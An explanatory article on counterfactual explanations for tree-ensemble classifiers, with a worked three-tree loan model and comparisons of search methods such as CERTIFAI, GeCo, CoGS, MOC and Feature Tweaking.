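# Counterfactual explanations for tree-ensemble classifiers and the feature robustness scores derived from them

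## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why are tree ensembles a special case?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approved and refused. A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a second input, close to the original, that the classifier puts in a different class. Someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that the same application with an income of £45,000 would have succeeded. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions.

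Wachter and colleagues' reason was mostly practical. A modern model can contain millions of interacting numbers, which a bank would struggle to explain to a customer. A counterfactual describes only how the model's output depends on its input. Wachter and colleagues hoped that this would help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before they apply again. There is also a legal reason to provide counterfactuals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, people are entitled to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, and it could be appropriate to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result.

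Engineers can also use the same calculation to check a model before anyone relies on it. They would want to know if a tiny change in one feature (a column of the input, such as income or age) flips many of the model's decisions. Feature robustness scores measure how easily such changes flip decisions.

### The definition, and what it leaves out

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier gives to an input x, and d(x, c) for the distance between x and another input c. The counterfactual is then the solution of a minimisation problem:

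minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) defines it this way and notes that several points may tie for the smallest distance. Many search methods return a point that changes the class but is not the closest one. We call any nearby point that changes the class a counterfactual, and use "nearest counterfactual" only for a point at the smallest distance.

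The philosopher David Lewis used counterfactuals, statements about the closest possible world, to analyse causation. Counterfactual explanations in machine learning make no causal claim. The calculation changes some features, holds the others fixed and records the classifier's output. In real life, a person who starts to earn more might also pay off debts or take on a bigger mortgage, but the calculation leaves out these effects. Wachter and colleagues openly accept this limitation because accurate causal models are very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay person. So "with £45,000 you would have got the loan" describes how the bank's software would have responded, not how a pay rise would affect someone's finances.

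The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average, because grades have a much smaller range than exam scores and even a huge change in them adds little to the distance. One student with a grade average of 3.7 received a counterfactual with an impossible average of −1.6. They then divided each feature's change by a measure of that feature's spread, and summed absolute changes instead of squares. The same student now kept the 3.7, and only the exam score changed, falling from 48.0 to 32.4 because the student's original prediction was above average. Sums of absolute changes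 tend to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanations shorter and easier to read.

A simple version of the same idea divides by the width of each feature's full range:

d(x, c) = Σ |xⱼ − cⱼ| / Rⱼ, where Rⱼ is the width of the range of feature j.

This is the range-scaled distance. Moving one feature from the bottom of its range to the top costs exactly 1, whatever its units.

### The same point as an adversarial example

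The same minimisation problem appears in computer security. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, and the usual way to find one is to look for the smallest change that flips the class. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, give the same formula and call it "optimal evasion", with spammers in mind rather than loan applicants. Wachter and colleagues remark that an adversarial change is a counterfactual "by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent.

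Freiesleben thinks counterfactuals and adversarial examples are still different. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, since a slightly altered 3 may really be a 9, but it has no adversarial examples because nobody can fool it. On this view, a point is adversarial because the classifier gets it wrong. He also allows an adversarial example to lie somewhat further away than the nearest one, since an attack can succeed without being the smallest possible. In his loan example, an applicant receives a counterfactual when she hears that a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan would have been enough. If she gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does, she has found an adversarial example.

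This distinction seems right but is hard to apply. Whether a point counts as adversarial depends on the true answer, which is often missing in lending because a bank rarely finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The search uses only the model, so it returns the same point whether or not that point is adversarial.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests. Each test compares one feature with a fixed number, the split threshold, and sends the input left or right. For example, a test might send incomes of at most 40 left and higher incomes right. After a few tests the input reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output.

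Single trees tend to fit the quirks of their training data, so people combine many of them into a tree ensemble. A random forest grows its trees separately, with some randomness in the data and features each tree uses. The trees then make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel when the forest averages their predictions, as *Ensemble methods* explains in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn. Boosted trees grow one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The boosted model's prediction is a base value plus one leaf value from every tree. The best-known software for boosting trees is XGBoost, which Chen and Guestrin describe in *XGBoost* (2016). Every top-ten team in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, used it.

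There are two ways to turn many trees into one decision. In hard voting each tree casts one vote for a class and the majority wins. In soft voting each tree contributes a score and the scores are added, so that a confident tree counts for more than a hesitant one. Breiman's original random forest used hard voting, while scikit-learn's implementation averages the trees' probabilities, which is a soft vote. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, cover both with one formula. The score of class y is

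s_y(x) = b_y + Σ wₜ sₜ,y(x),

where b_y is a constant, wₜ is the weight of tree t, and sₜ,y(x) is what tree t gives to class y. The class with the highest score wins. Under hard voting all the weights are 1 and each sₜ,y is either 0 or 1. With only two classes it is enough to keep a single sum and check whether it lies above 0.

Tree ensembles were long the default for tabular data, but are less clearly so now. Their main rivals are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many other tables, often synthetic, that predict on a new table by using its labelled rows as context. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which builds such models, puts them ahead of boosted trees on standard benchmarks, where training and test rows are drawn at random from the same pool. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models matched or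 beat the others on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on "grouped" data, where a model must predict for a group it has never seen, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reported in September 2026 that its newest model ranks first overall on that benchmark, though tuned neural networks still lead on the grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. In medicine, *TabBioMed* (2026) found foundation models in several of the top positions and tree ensembles still competitive. Random forests and XGBoost are therefore no longer the strongest models for clean, mid-sized tables, but they remain a good choice for many others.

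### A loan model with nine cells

A very small ensemble is enough to show what is special about trees. Suppose a bank looks at two features, income from 0 to 100 and debt from 0 to 50 (in thousands, say), and adds up the outputs of three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −1.5 if income is at most 40, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +1 if debt is at most 20, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives +1 if income is above 60. If it is not, the tree gives +1 when debt is at most 10 and −1 when it is higher.

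The bank approves the loan if the sum is above 0. The trees compare income only with 40 and 60, and debt only with 10 and 20, so these four thresholds divide the space of applications into nine boxes, called cells. All applicants in a cell take the same path through every tree and so get the same sum.

| | Debt up to 10 | Debt 10 to 20 | Debt above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income up to 40** | 0.5, approve | −1.5, refuse (P3) | −3.5, refuse (P1) |
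| **Income 40 to 60** | 3, approve | 1, approve | −1, refuse (P2) |
| **Income above 60** | 3, approve | 3, approve | 1, approve |

A value exactly on a threshold belongs to the lower cell. Each of the three cells where the bank refuses applicants contains one example, written as (income, debt): P1 at (35, 25), P2 at (52, 25) and P3 at (35, 15).

This is a soft vote. A hard vote, which counts each tree's output as a yes or no according to its sign, happens to give the same decision in all nine cells. But if tree 1 gave −2.5 instead of −1.5 to low incomes, the sum in the top left cell would drop from 0.5 to −0.5 and the bank would refuse under the soft vote, while the hard vote would still be two to one in favour.

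### No slope to follow

The flat cells spoil the standard way of finding counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues start from the model's numerical score, which can also be written f, and choose a target score y′ that would mean a different decision. Then they minimise

λ (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c),

and increase the weight λ until the score of c is close enough to the target. They do this by gradient descent, which means moving c a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the total. It works well for neural networks, because there almost any small change in the input changes the score a little, and the slope shows which way to go.

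Gradient descent does not move from P1, however large λ becomes. The sum is −3.5 at incomes of 35, 36 and 39.9, and then it jumps. Its slope is zero in every direction inside a cell and undefined on a threshold. The only part of the formula that still has a slope is the distance d, which pulls c back towards the applicant's original values. More generally, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) state in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* that gradients are not applicable to a forest because its output is piecewise constant.

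### A finite search, but a very large one

An applicant could move to infinitely many combinations of income and debt, but all points in a cell get the same decision, so only the closest point in each cell matters. That point is easy to find. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that, for each feature separately, one can take the middle value of the cell's lower edge, its upper edge and the applicant's own value. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) similarly describes the nearest counterfactual as the projection of the input onto the nearest box with a different label.

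In the cell with income 40 to 60 and debt 10 to 20, the closest point to P1 has income 40, the middle value of 40, 60 and 35, and debt 20, the middle value of 10, 20 and 25. Its range-scaled distance from P1 is 5/100 + 5/50 = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The other five cells where the bank approves are all further away. Raising income alone past 60 gives a distance of 0.25, cutting debt alone to 10 gives 0.30, and the remaining three cells are at distances of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.55. P1's nearest counterfactual therefore lies just past income 40, with debt at 20.

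P1's income must exceed 40 because an income of exactly 40 still counts as low. Any income above 40 is enough, so the distance from P1 to an approved point can be arbitrarily close to 0.15 but never equal to it. If incomes come in whole units, P1 needs an income of 41, and the distance is 0.16.

It matters that the point is the nearest one, because a point that is merely near can include unnecessary changes. Suppose the bank told P1 to aim for an income of 61 and a debt of 20. The bank would approve that application, but it would also approve an income of 61 with the old debt of 25. P1 would wrongly conclude that the debt had to come down. Freiesleben gives essentially this reason for requiring the smallest distance in the definition.

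Applicant P2 shows how scaling can change which counterfactual is nearest. P2 can get the loan by cutting debt from 25 to 20 or by raising income from 52 to just over 60. In raw units, the debt change is smaller, at 5 against 8. When each change is divided by its feature's range, the income change is smaller, at 0.08 against 0.10, because income has a wider range. Neither answer is inherently more correct. A bank that reports only the nearest counterfactual has already decided how to compare a unit of income with a unit of debt, and P2 might well prefer the other route.

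You can do all this by hand with nine cells, but the number of cells grows fast. Dividing the space at every threshold splits a feature with k thresholds into k + 1 intervals, and the total number of cells is the product of these interval counts across all features. The loan example has 3 × 3 cells, while ten features with twenty thresholds each would give 21 to the power of 10, or about 17 trillion.

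Counting by leaves is more efficient, since an input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that T trees with L leaves each can produce at most L^T regions. The loan trees have 2, 2 and 3 leaves, which makes 12 combinations. Four are impossible, such as one that requires an income both at most 40 and above 60. The other eight match the table, except that two of its cells merge because no tree tests whether debt exceeds 10 when income is above 60.

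Impossible combinations also reduce the number of regions in real forests, but not by enough to make checking every region feasible. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the non-empty regions of random forests on several small datasets, the number passed a million after only a handful of trees, and forests in practical use can have hundreds or thousands. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is both exact and fast for every forest.

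## How does an evolutionary search find a counterfactual within feature ranges?

A large forest has too many cells to check them all, so most methods check only some. An evolutionary search, also known as a genetic algorithm, chooses which ones partly by chance. It keeps a population of candidate inputs and, in each round, called a generation, makes new candidates by altering and mixing the best ones so far. The search needs only the model's prediction for each candidate, so the same program can work on a random forest, XGBoost or a neural network.

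### CERTIFAI's loop

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, applied this idea to the minimisation problem given earlier. Their algorithm, which has the same name as the paper, works like this:

1. Draw random points that the model puts in a different class from the input x.
2. Give each point c the fitness 1/d(x, c), so that closer points are fitter, and select the fittest.
3. Mutate some of the selected points, which means changing some of their feature values arbitrarily. The mutation probability is 0.2.
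4. Cross over some of them, which means swapping some feature values between points. The crossover probability is 0.5.
5. Delete any point that has fallen back into the class of x, and calculate the fitness of the new points that remain.
6. Go back to step 2 until the maximum number of generations is reached, then return the fittest point.

Every survivor is therefore a counterfactual from the start, and the generations only bring the population closer to x.

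Sharma and colleagues set the population size to the square of the number of features, capped at 30,000, and chose the number of generations by trying several values. In their experiments on tabular data, they used larger populations than this formula gives. For a diabetes dataset with 8 features, they used 500 points instead of 64, and 300 generations. For an income dataset with 14 features, they used 1,000 points instead of 196, and 500 generations. The cap limited the population size for images of handwritten digits, where each of the 784 pixels is a feature.

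Tables often mix continuous features, such as income, with categorical ones, such as occupation, and a distance has to handle both. CERTIFAI's is

d(x, c) = (n_con / n) · NormAbs(x, c) + (n_cat / n) · SimpMat(x, c),

where n_con and n_cat are the numbers of continuous and categorical features and n is their total. NormAbs measures absolute changes in the continuous features, scaled by each feature's typical spread when training data are available. SimpMat measures how many categories differ. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, in *CERTIFAI*, as they published it in 2020, dropped the two weights and simply added the parts. This could change the results quite a lot. If each part is an average over its own features, the weighted version treats all features alike, while in the unweighted version a single categorical feature counts as much as ten continuous ones together.

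### One generation for P1

Applicant P1 in the loan example has an income of 35 and a debt of 25. Suppose two of the random starting points are (70, 30) and (45, 15), both of which the bank approves. Their range-scaled distances from P1 are 35/100 + 5/50 = 0.45 and 10/100 + 10/50 = 0.30, so their fitnesses are about 2.2 and 3.3. Crossover swaps their debts, which gives (70, 15) and (45, 30). A mutation then changes the debt in the original point (45, 15) from 15 to 19.

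| Candidate | Where it came from | Bank's decision | Distance from P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 30) | random start | approve | 0.45 |
| (45, 15) | random start | approve | 0.30 |
| (45, 30) | crossover | refuse, so deleted | 0.20 |
| (70, 15) | crossover | approve | 0.55 |
| (45, 19) | mutation | approve | 0.22 |

Crossover produced no better candidate here, because one child is classified as a refusal and the other is further from P1 than either parent. Mutation produced (45, 19), which is now the best candidate. It is already in the cell that contains P1's nearest counterfactual, but its distance from P1 is still almost 50% greater than the 0.15 at the cell's corner.

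The search reaches the corner slowly because it is not given the thresholds, 40 for income and 20 for debt, and can only approach them through random mutations. If a mutation redraws the debt anywhere between 0 and 50, the chance of an improvement is 2%, because only values between 19 and 20 are better. If it redraws the income anywhere between 0 and 100, the chance is 5%, because only values between 40 and 45 are better.

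### Where the ranges come from

CERTIFAI draws its points from a permitted space W, which combines one set of allowed values for each feature. The set is an interval for a continuous feature and a list for a categorical one. A feature that cannot change, such as race, is kept at its present value, and Sharma and colleagues call this muting the feature.

Two people whom a neural network classed as at risk of diabetes illustrate why the constraints matter. Without constraints, the search proposed that the first person reduce their body mass index (BMI) from 35.3 to 10.1, which would mean extreme starvation. With constraints, it left BMI alone and lowered glucose from 115 to 71. For the second person, the unconstrained search raised age from 34 to 44, while the constrained search lowered glucose from 168 to 89. The model here is not a tree ensemble, but the problem is not specific to neural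 networks, because the definition of a counterfactual does not require that a person could survive the proposed change.

The age example is also odd because one would expect the risk of diabetes to rise with age. A patient has no use for this counterfactual, but an engineer might, because it shows that the model responds strangely to age. So the right ranges depend partly on whether the aim is to advise someone or to test the model.

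Feature ranges can come from three main sources. The easiest is the data, since a program can read off each feature's smallest and largest values. The search in *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) is stricter and only uses values that occur in the data. The analyst can also group features, such as education and income, so that the search only uses combinations found in the data. However, mistakes in the data can make the ranges wrong. A single missing BMI stored as 0 would extend the range down to 0 and allow the BMI of 10.1 again.

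Knowledge of the subject can also supply limits that the data lack. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, went through five datasets by hand and marked which features may only rise, may only fall or must stay fixed. In their credit dataset, 8 of the 20 features must stay fixed and 3 may only rise. This takes work and judgement, but only once per dataset.

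Finally, a feature's range can come from the person's own situation. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who earns $10,000. Advice to earn $900,000 would be useless to this user, who could limit the search to incomes between $10,000 and $15,000. In the 2020 version of CERTIFAI, the model's developer supplies default constraints and the user can override them. GeCo has a small rule language for writing such constraints. The rule "age can only increase" becomes "age at least 22" for a 22-year-old, and another rule requires her age to rise by more than four years if the counterfactual gives her a higher degree.

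P1's nearest counterfactual depends on the chosen ranges. With the full ranges, it is at a distance of 0.15. If P1 can't earn more than 38, the nearest counterfactual cuts the debt to 10, at a distance of 0.30. If P1 can earn up to 45 but can't reduce the debt, no permitted application gets the loan, so CERTIFAI returns no solution and prompts the user to widen the ranges.

Range-scaled distance always divides by the feature's full range, even when the search is limited to a narrower one, so that distances for different people stay comparable. If P1's income range shrinks to 35–45 and the program divides by the new width of 10, a rise of 5 counts as a distance of 0.50 instead of 0.05.

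### GeCo starts from the other side

CERTIFAI deletes every refused candidate, which can trap the search at a counterfactual that isn't the nearest. Suppose the best candidate so far for P1 is (61, 25), which gets the loan through income alone at a distance of 0.26. In whole units, the nearest counterfactual is (41, 20), at a distance of 0.16, and reaching it requires changing both features. If the income falls first, the bank refuses the loan and CERTIFAI deletes the candidate. If the debt falls first, the bank still approves the loan, but the distance rises to 0.36, so selection is less likely to keep the candidate. The search needs either a mutation that changes both features at once or a worse candidate that survives long enough for the second feature to change.

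GeCo avoids this problem by starting from the input and keeping refused candidates. In the first generation, it creates 20 candidates for each feature group, changing only that group, and keeps the best 100 overall. P1 would have only 40 candidates, so GeCo would keep them all. One might be (41, 25), which the bank refuses. In the next generation, GeCo changes features that a candidate has not changed yet, so changing the debt to 20 turns (41, 25) into (41, 20).

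To rank approved and refused candidates together, Schleich and Zhang use the score

- dist(x, c) if the model's output M(c) is above 0.5, and
- dist(x, c) + 1 + (1 − M(c)) otherwise,

where lower is better and dist always lies between 0 and 1. The extra 1 puts every counterfactual ahead of every refused candidate. The last term favours refused candidates that the model almost accepts, so the search has something to aim at before it has found any counterfactual.

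GeCo's crossover is also less random than CERTIFAI's. It takes the best candidate that changes one set of features and the best that changes another, and combines their changes. The search stops when the five best candidates are all counterfactuals and a new generation replaces none of them. GeCo normally changes each feature only once, so it can miss the best value of a feature with many possible values. Schleich and Zhang offer a variant that redraws changed features closer to their original values.

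"GeCo: Quality Counterfactual Explanations in Real Time" compares GeCo with its own implementation of CERTIFAI on 5,000 inputs that a single decision tree had rejected. It uses a single tree because another method in the comparison took about 30 minutes per explanation on a random forest. On a credit card dataset, GeCo changed 1.27 features on average and CERTIFAI changed 3.15. CERTIFAI also took 5.6 times as long, and on an income dataset it found no counterfactual for 2.1% of inputs, while GeCo always found one.

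Some of this gap may come from how CERTIFAI was reimplemented. Its code was not public, and Schleich and Zhang could not tell from the paper how to generate the starting population, so they used rows of the dataset that already had the good outcome and met the constraints. The failures happened when no such rows existed. Random points might have worked better on those inputs, though finding enough with the good outcome could be slow if that outcome is rare. The difference in the number of changed features is more convincing because it follows from GeCo's design, which starts by changing one feature and changes more only when that helps.

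Schleich and Zhang also tested GeCo on artificial classifiers where they knew the best answer. Each classifier required up to 12 features to pass a threshold, and GeCo always found a counterfactual at close to the smallest possible distance. This is encouraging, but each threshold applied to only one feature, whereas in a forest, whether changing one feature helps often depends on the others.

### CoGS and its comparison with other searches

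Virgolin and Fracaros designed a more conventional genetic algorithm called CoGS, with 1,000 candidates and 100 generations. It starts from random points in the feature ranges but copies some values from x. Like GeCo, it keeps refused candidates. It selects survivors by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one.

With the settings in the paper, its mutation moves a numerical feature by at most 12.5% of the feature's range in either direction, and a value that would leave the range stops at the limit. For the candidate (45, 19), these small steps raise the chance of an improvement from 5% to 20% for a change in income and from 2% to 8% for a change in debt. However, a candidate may need several steps to cross a wide refused region.

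CoGS minimises a loss that is the sum of half the average range-scaled change, half the share of features that changed, and 1 if the candidate has the wrong class. The last term is cruder than GeCo's penalty because it is the same for every candidate with the wrong class. The original input has the lowest loss of these candidates, so until the search finds a counterfactual, minimising the loss moves it back towards that input.

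To see whether CoGS was good enough for their later tests of robustness, Virgolin and Fracaros compared it with four other methods that need no gradients:

- DiCE is a library of counterfactual methods, from which they used the genetic algorithm in two configurations.
- Growing Spheres samples points around x at increasing distances until it finds a counterfactual.
- LORE samples the neighbourhood of x, fits a small decision tree to the samples and reads a rule off that tree.
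- Nelder–Mead is a classic optimisation method that moves a small cluster of points towards lower values.

The table gives the percentage of inputs for which each method found a counterfactual when the model was a random forest.

| Method | Credit risk | Income | House price | Productivity | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DiCE (both configurations) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
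| Growing Spheres | 46 | 89 | 100 | 86 | 30 |
| LORE | 56 | 20 | 68 | 24 | 60 |
| Nelder–Mead | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

DiCE succeeded as often as CoGS, but its counterfactuals usually had a clearly higher loss. Nelder–Mead rarely found a counterfactual, but those it found were about as good as those of CoGS. Virgolin and Fracaros think Nelder–Mead searches the area right next to x well and fails when the counterfactual is further away.

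The comparison somewhat favours CoGS. Growing Spheres and Nelder–Mead can't handle categorical features, so Virgolin and Fracaros had them treat categories as numbers and round at the end. Growing Spheres did perfectly on house prices, where only one feature is categorical. They gave LORE a smaller budget and fewer inputs because it was so slow. They ran all the methods without constraints on which features may change, because only DiCE and CoGS support them. Still, CoGS generally found closer counterfactuals than DiCE, which handles mixed data and had a similar budget.

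### Several objectives at once

CoGS's loss ranks a different counterfactual first for P1 than distance alone does. The nearest counterfactual, (41, 20), changes both features, so its loss is 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54. The candidate (61, 25) is further away but changes only income, so its loss is 0.065 + 0.25 = 0.315. CoGS would therefore select (61, 25). This is reasonable, since one large change may well be easier than two small ones. But it depends on giving distance and the number of changes a weight of one half each, and it's hard to say why those weights should be equal.

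Multi-objective search postpones that decision. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed a method called MOC that treats the goals separately and returns a range of compromises. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package for the R language, list its four objectives, all to be made as small as possible:

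- how far the model's output is from the desired range of outputs, which is 0 for a true counterfactual
- the distance from x, as the average range-scaled change per feature
- the number of features changed
- the distance to the closest rows of the training data, as a measure of how realistic the point is.

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If only distance and number of changes count for P1, (41, 20) dominates (45, 19) because both change two features and (41, 20) is closer. Similarly, (61, 25) dominates (35, 10), which cuts only debt at a distance of 0.30, because both change one feature and (61, 25) is closer. Neither of the remaining candidates, (41, 20) and (61, 25), dominates the other. A set of undominated candidates like this is called a Pareto set, and P1 can choose from it. If the fourth objective counted too,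 (35, 10) might also belong to the set, because it could resemble real applicants more than (61, 25) does.

MOC builds on NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that sorts the population by dominance and, among candidates of equal rank, favors those in less crowded areas. NSGA-II measures crowding by the objective values, and MOC also uses the feature values to avoid filling the set with near copies of one application. After each mutation and crossover, MOC resets some features to their values in x to limit the number of changes. It can also start with more changes in the features that most affect the prediction, which it identifies by moving one feature of x at a time through its range and measuring how much the prediction varies. The search ends after a fixed number of generations or when the set as a whole has stopped improving for a while.

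Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues tested MOC on six datasets with five kinds of model, including random forests and XGBoost. They compared it with WhatIf, which returns the closest data rows with the desired prediction, and with NICE, which copies values one at a time from such a row into x. Before the comparison, they removed all candidates that did not reach the desired prediction. On average, MOC's counterfactuals were closer to x and changed fewer features, while those of NICE and WhatIf were closer to the training data, as expected, because both methods take their values from real rows. MOC scored best on a combined measure of the three objectives, with NICE close behind.

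That last step matters because MOC returns many candidates that don't reach the desired class. Reaching it is only one of MOC's four objectives, and a candidate can survive by scoring well on the others. In the extreme case, P1's original application has a distance of 0 and no changed features, so no other candidate can dominate it, even though it is still refused. MOC's optional penalty for candidates too far from the desired prediction reduces the problem.

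Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, ranked the objectives by importance instead. Their algorithm compares two candidates on the most important objective first, and moves on to the next only if the difference is at most 0.01. In this lexicographic order, getting the right class always comes first and resemblance to the data always comes last. They tried both orders for the two objectives in between, distance and number of changes. For P1, putting distance before number of changes selects (41, 20), and the reverse order selects (61, 25). The user still has to choose the order, but an order is easier to justify than a set of weights.

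They kept the rest of MOC's code, including the mutation, crossover and population size of 20, and compared the two algorithms on five datasets with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. About 94% of the points returned by the new algorithm had the desired class, compared with 45% for MOC. The results for random forests without the extension described below were similar, about 89% compared with 49%.

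MOC returned around 60 points per input and the new algorithm returned one, so even after discarding those that didn't change the class, a user of MOC would typically have dozens left. On the other objectives the results were mixed. MOC's points were closer to x on average, at 0.042 against about 0.06, but that average includes the points that never changed class, and it is easy to stay close to x without changing the class. Doyle-Finch and Freitas also compared individual points in pairs. When they used dominance, the standard MOC was built to meet, about 90% of pairs had no winner and MOC won most of the rest. When they used lexicographic comparison, which the new algorithm was built for, the new algorithm won more than 80% of pairs.

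The extension concerns people who change a feature by more than the counterfactual requires. Someone who is told that a salary of £50,000 would be enough, and then finds a job at £55,000, will expect to get the loan. A forest might still reject them, because another threshold between the two salaries could reverse the decision. Doyle-Finch and Freitas therefore move each changed numerical feature further in the same direction, in about ten steps, until it reaches the limit of the training data. The counterfactual's resilience is the share of these steps that keep the desired class, and they add it to the most important objective. With this extension, every counterfactual that the new algorithm returned for a random forest had the desired class. In the loan model, higher income and lower debt never make approval less likely, so resilience would always be perfect.

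### What suits trees and what does not

Evolutionary search doesn't need a gradient, which tree ensembles lack, because a mutation can move an input across a threshold into another cell. It handles categorical features as easily as numeric ones by swapping one category for another. Feature ranges are also simple to add, and a single run can return several different counterfactuals. Sharma and colleagues report two for one person in the income dataset: a bachelor's degree and a managerial job, or a 70-hour week in the private sector instead of 50 hours in local government.

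An evolutionary search needs many predictions. A CoGS run with 1,000 candidates and 100 generations makes about 100,000 predictions for one input, which in a forest of 500 trees requires about 50 million passes through a tree. GeCo evaluated fewer candidates, between about 15,000 and 63,000 on average in experiments with a forest of that size. It can also save time by computing in advance the result of every test on features that a group of candidates has not changed. This made the selection step up to 3.2 times faster on a random forest, but it requires access to the trees, so it can't be used when the model is a black box.

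The results also depend on chance. For P1, one run might end at (41, 20), another at (61, 25) and a third at (35, 10), since no small change to any of these produces an approved application closer to P1. Virgolin and Fracaros ran each search five times (three for LORE) and kept the best result, so their figures are better than a single run would give. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that CERTIFAI may miss the best counterfactual, and argue that any practical method for arbitrary models has the same weakness. An unlucky search can make the nearest counterfactual seem further away than it is, but never closer. When people turn these distances into robustness scores, as Sharma and colleagues do for whole models, a poor search therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

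The search also wastes much of its effort inside cells. The loan model has only nine different outputs, so a search with a population of 1,000 would compute the same ones many times. Once the search has found (45, 15), it still has to approach the corner of the cell by trial and error. A program that could read the thresholds would move the income to just above 40 and the debt to 20 in one step.

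## How do faster searches use the structure of the trees?

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a list of conditions, such as "income at most 60 and debt at most 10". A program with access to the trees can use these lists to work out which values would send an applicant to a given leaf. But the decision depends on which leaf the applicant reaches in every tree. Checking every combination of leaves would take too long, so the methods below check only some.

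### Feature Tweaking tries one tree at a time

Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, treat each suitable leaf as a suggestion and test it on the whole ensemble:

1. Find the trees that vote for the present class.
2. In each of these trees, list every path that ends in a leaf of the wanted class.
3. For each path, change the input just enough to follow it.
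4. Run the changed input through the whole ensemble, and discard it if the class stays the same.
5. Return the closest input that remains.

"Just enough" means passing each threshold by a small margin ε. P1 has an income of 35 and a debt of 25. All three loan trees vote against P1, so the method tries all four approving leaves. The distances here ignore ε.

| Tree | Path | Changed application | Sum | Decision | Distance |
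|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income above 40 | (just over 40, 25) | −1 | refuse | 0.05 |
| 2 | debt at most 20 | (35, 20) | −1.5 | refuse | 0.10 |
| 3 | income above 60 | (just over 60, 25) | 1 | approve | 0.25 |
| 3 | income at most 60, debt at most 10 | (35, 10) | 0.5 | approve | 0.30 |

Feature Tweaking's counterfactual for P1 therefore raises income to just over 60, at a distance of 0.25. The nearest counterfactual is at 0.15, so the overshoot is a factor of about 1.7. The method misses the nearest one because reaching it requires meeting both Tree 1's condition and Tree 2's, and no single path contains both. The method finds the nearest counterfactual for P2 and P3 because each needs only one change.

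Tolomei and colleagues' algorithm is exact for a single tree, apart from the margin ε, and over the list of candidates it builds. P1 shows that it is not exact for ensembles in general, although they describe its solution as "exact".

As printed, their formula also moves every feature on a path to its threshold, even if the input already meets the condition. On the last path in the table, this would unnecessarily raise P1's income from 35 to almost 60, and the distance would be 0.55 instead of 0.30. It is better to change only what the path requires, as *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) does by computing the smallest change that reaches each leaf's box.

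Feature Tweaking can also find nothing at all, if every suggestion fails in step 4. Tolomei and colleagues tested it on adverts from Yahoo's ad network, with a forest of 1,000 trees that predicted from 45 features whether visitors would stay long on the advertiser's page. The share of low-quality adverts for which it found a counterfactual depended on ε, measured in standard deviations:

| ε | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
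|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts with a counterfactual | 58.5% | 64.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 63.2% |

The safety margin ε matters this much because a larger margin can push a failed suggestion past a second threshold. If ε were 21% of each feature's range, Tree 1 would suggest an income of 61 for P1 instead of just over 40, and the bank would approve it. The same margin would lower Tree 3's debt of 10 to −0.5, which is impossible. Raising ε is therefore partly a crude way to search further out, and it makes the suggested changes larger.

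Tolomei and colleagues chose an ε of 0.05, which left more than a third of the adverts without recommendations. Yahoo's advertising staff rated 57.3% of the resulting recommendations as helpful. That figure depends on the forest's accuracy as well as the search, since an advert that the forest now classifies as good may still be bad.

The running time grows quickly with the size of the forest, because doubling the number of trees roughly doubles the number of suggestions, and each suggestion has to pass through twice as many trees. But the work is easy to split across processors, and *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* reports that its parallel version runs faster than the existing public versions.

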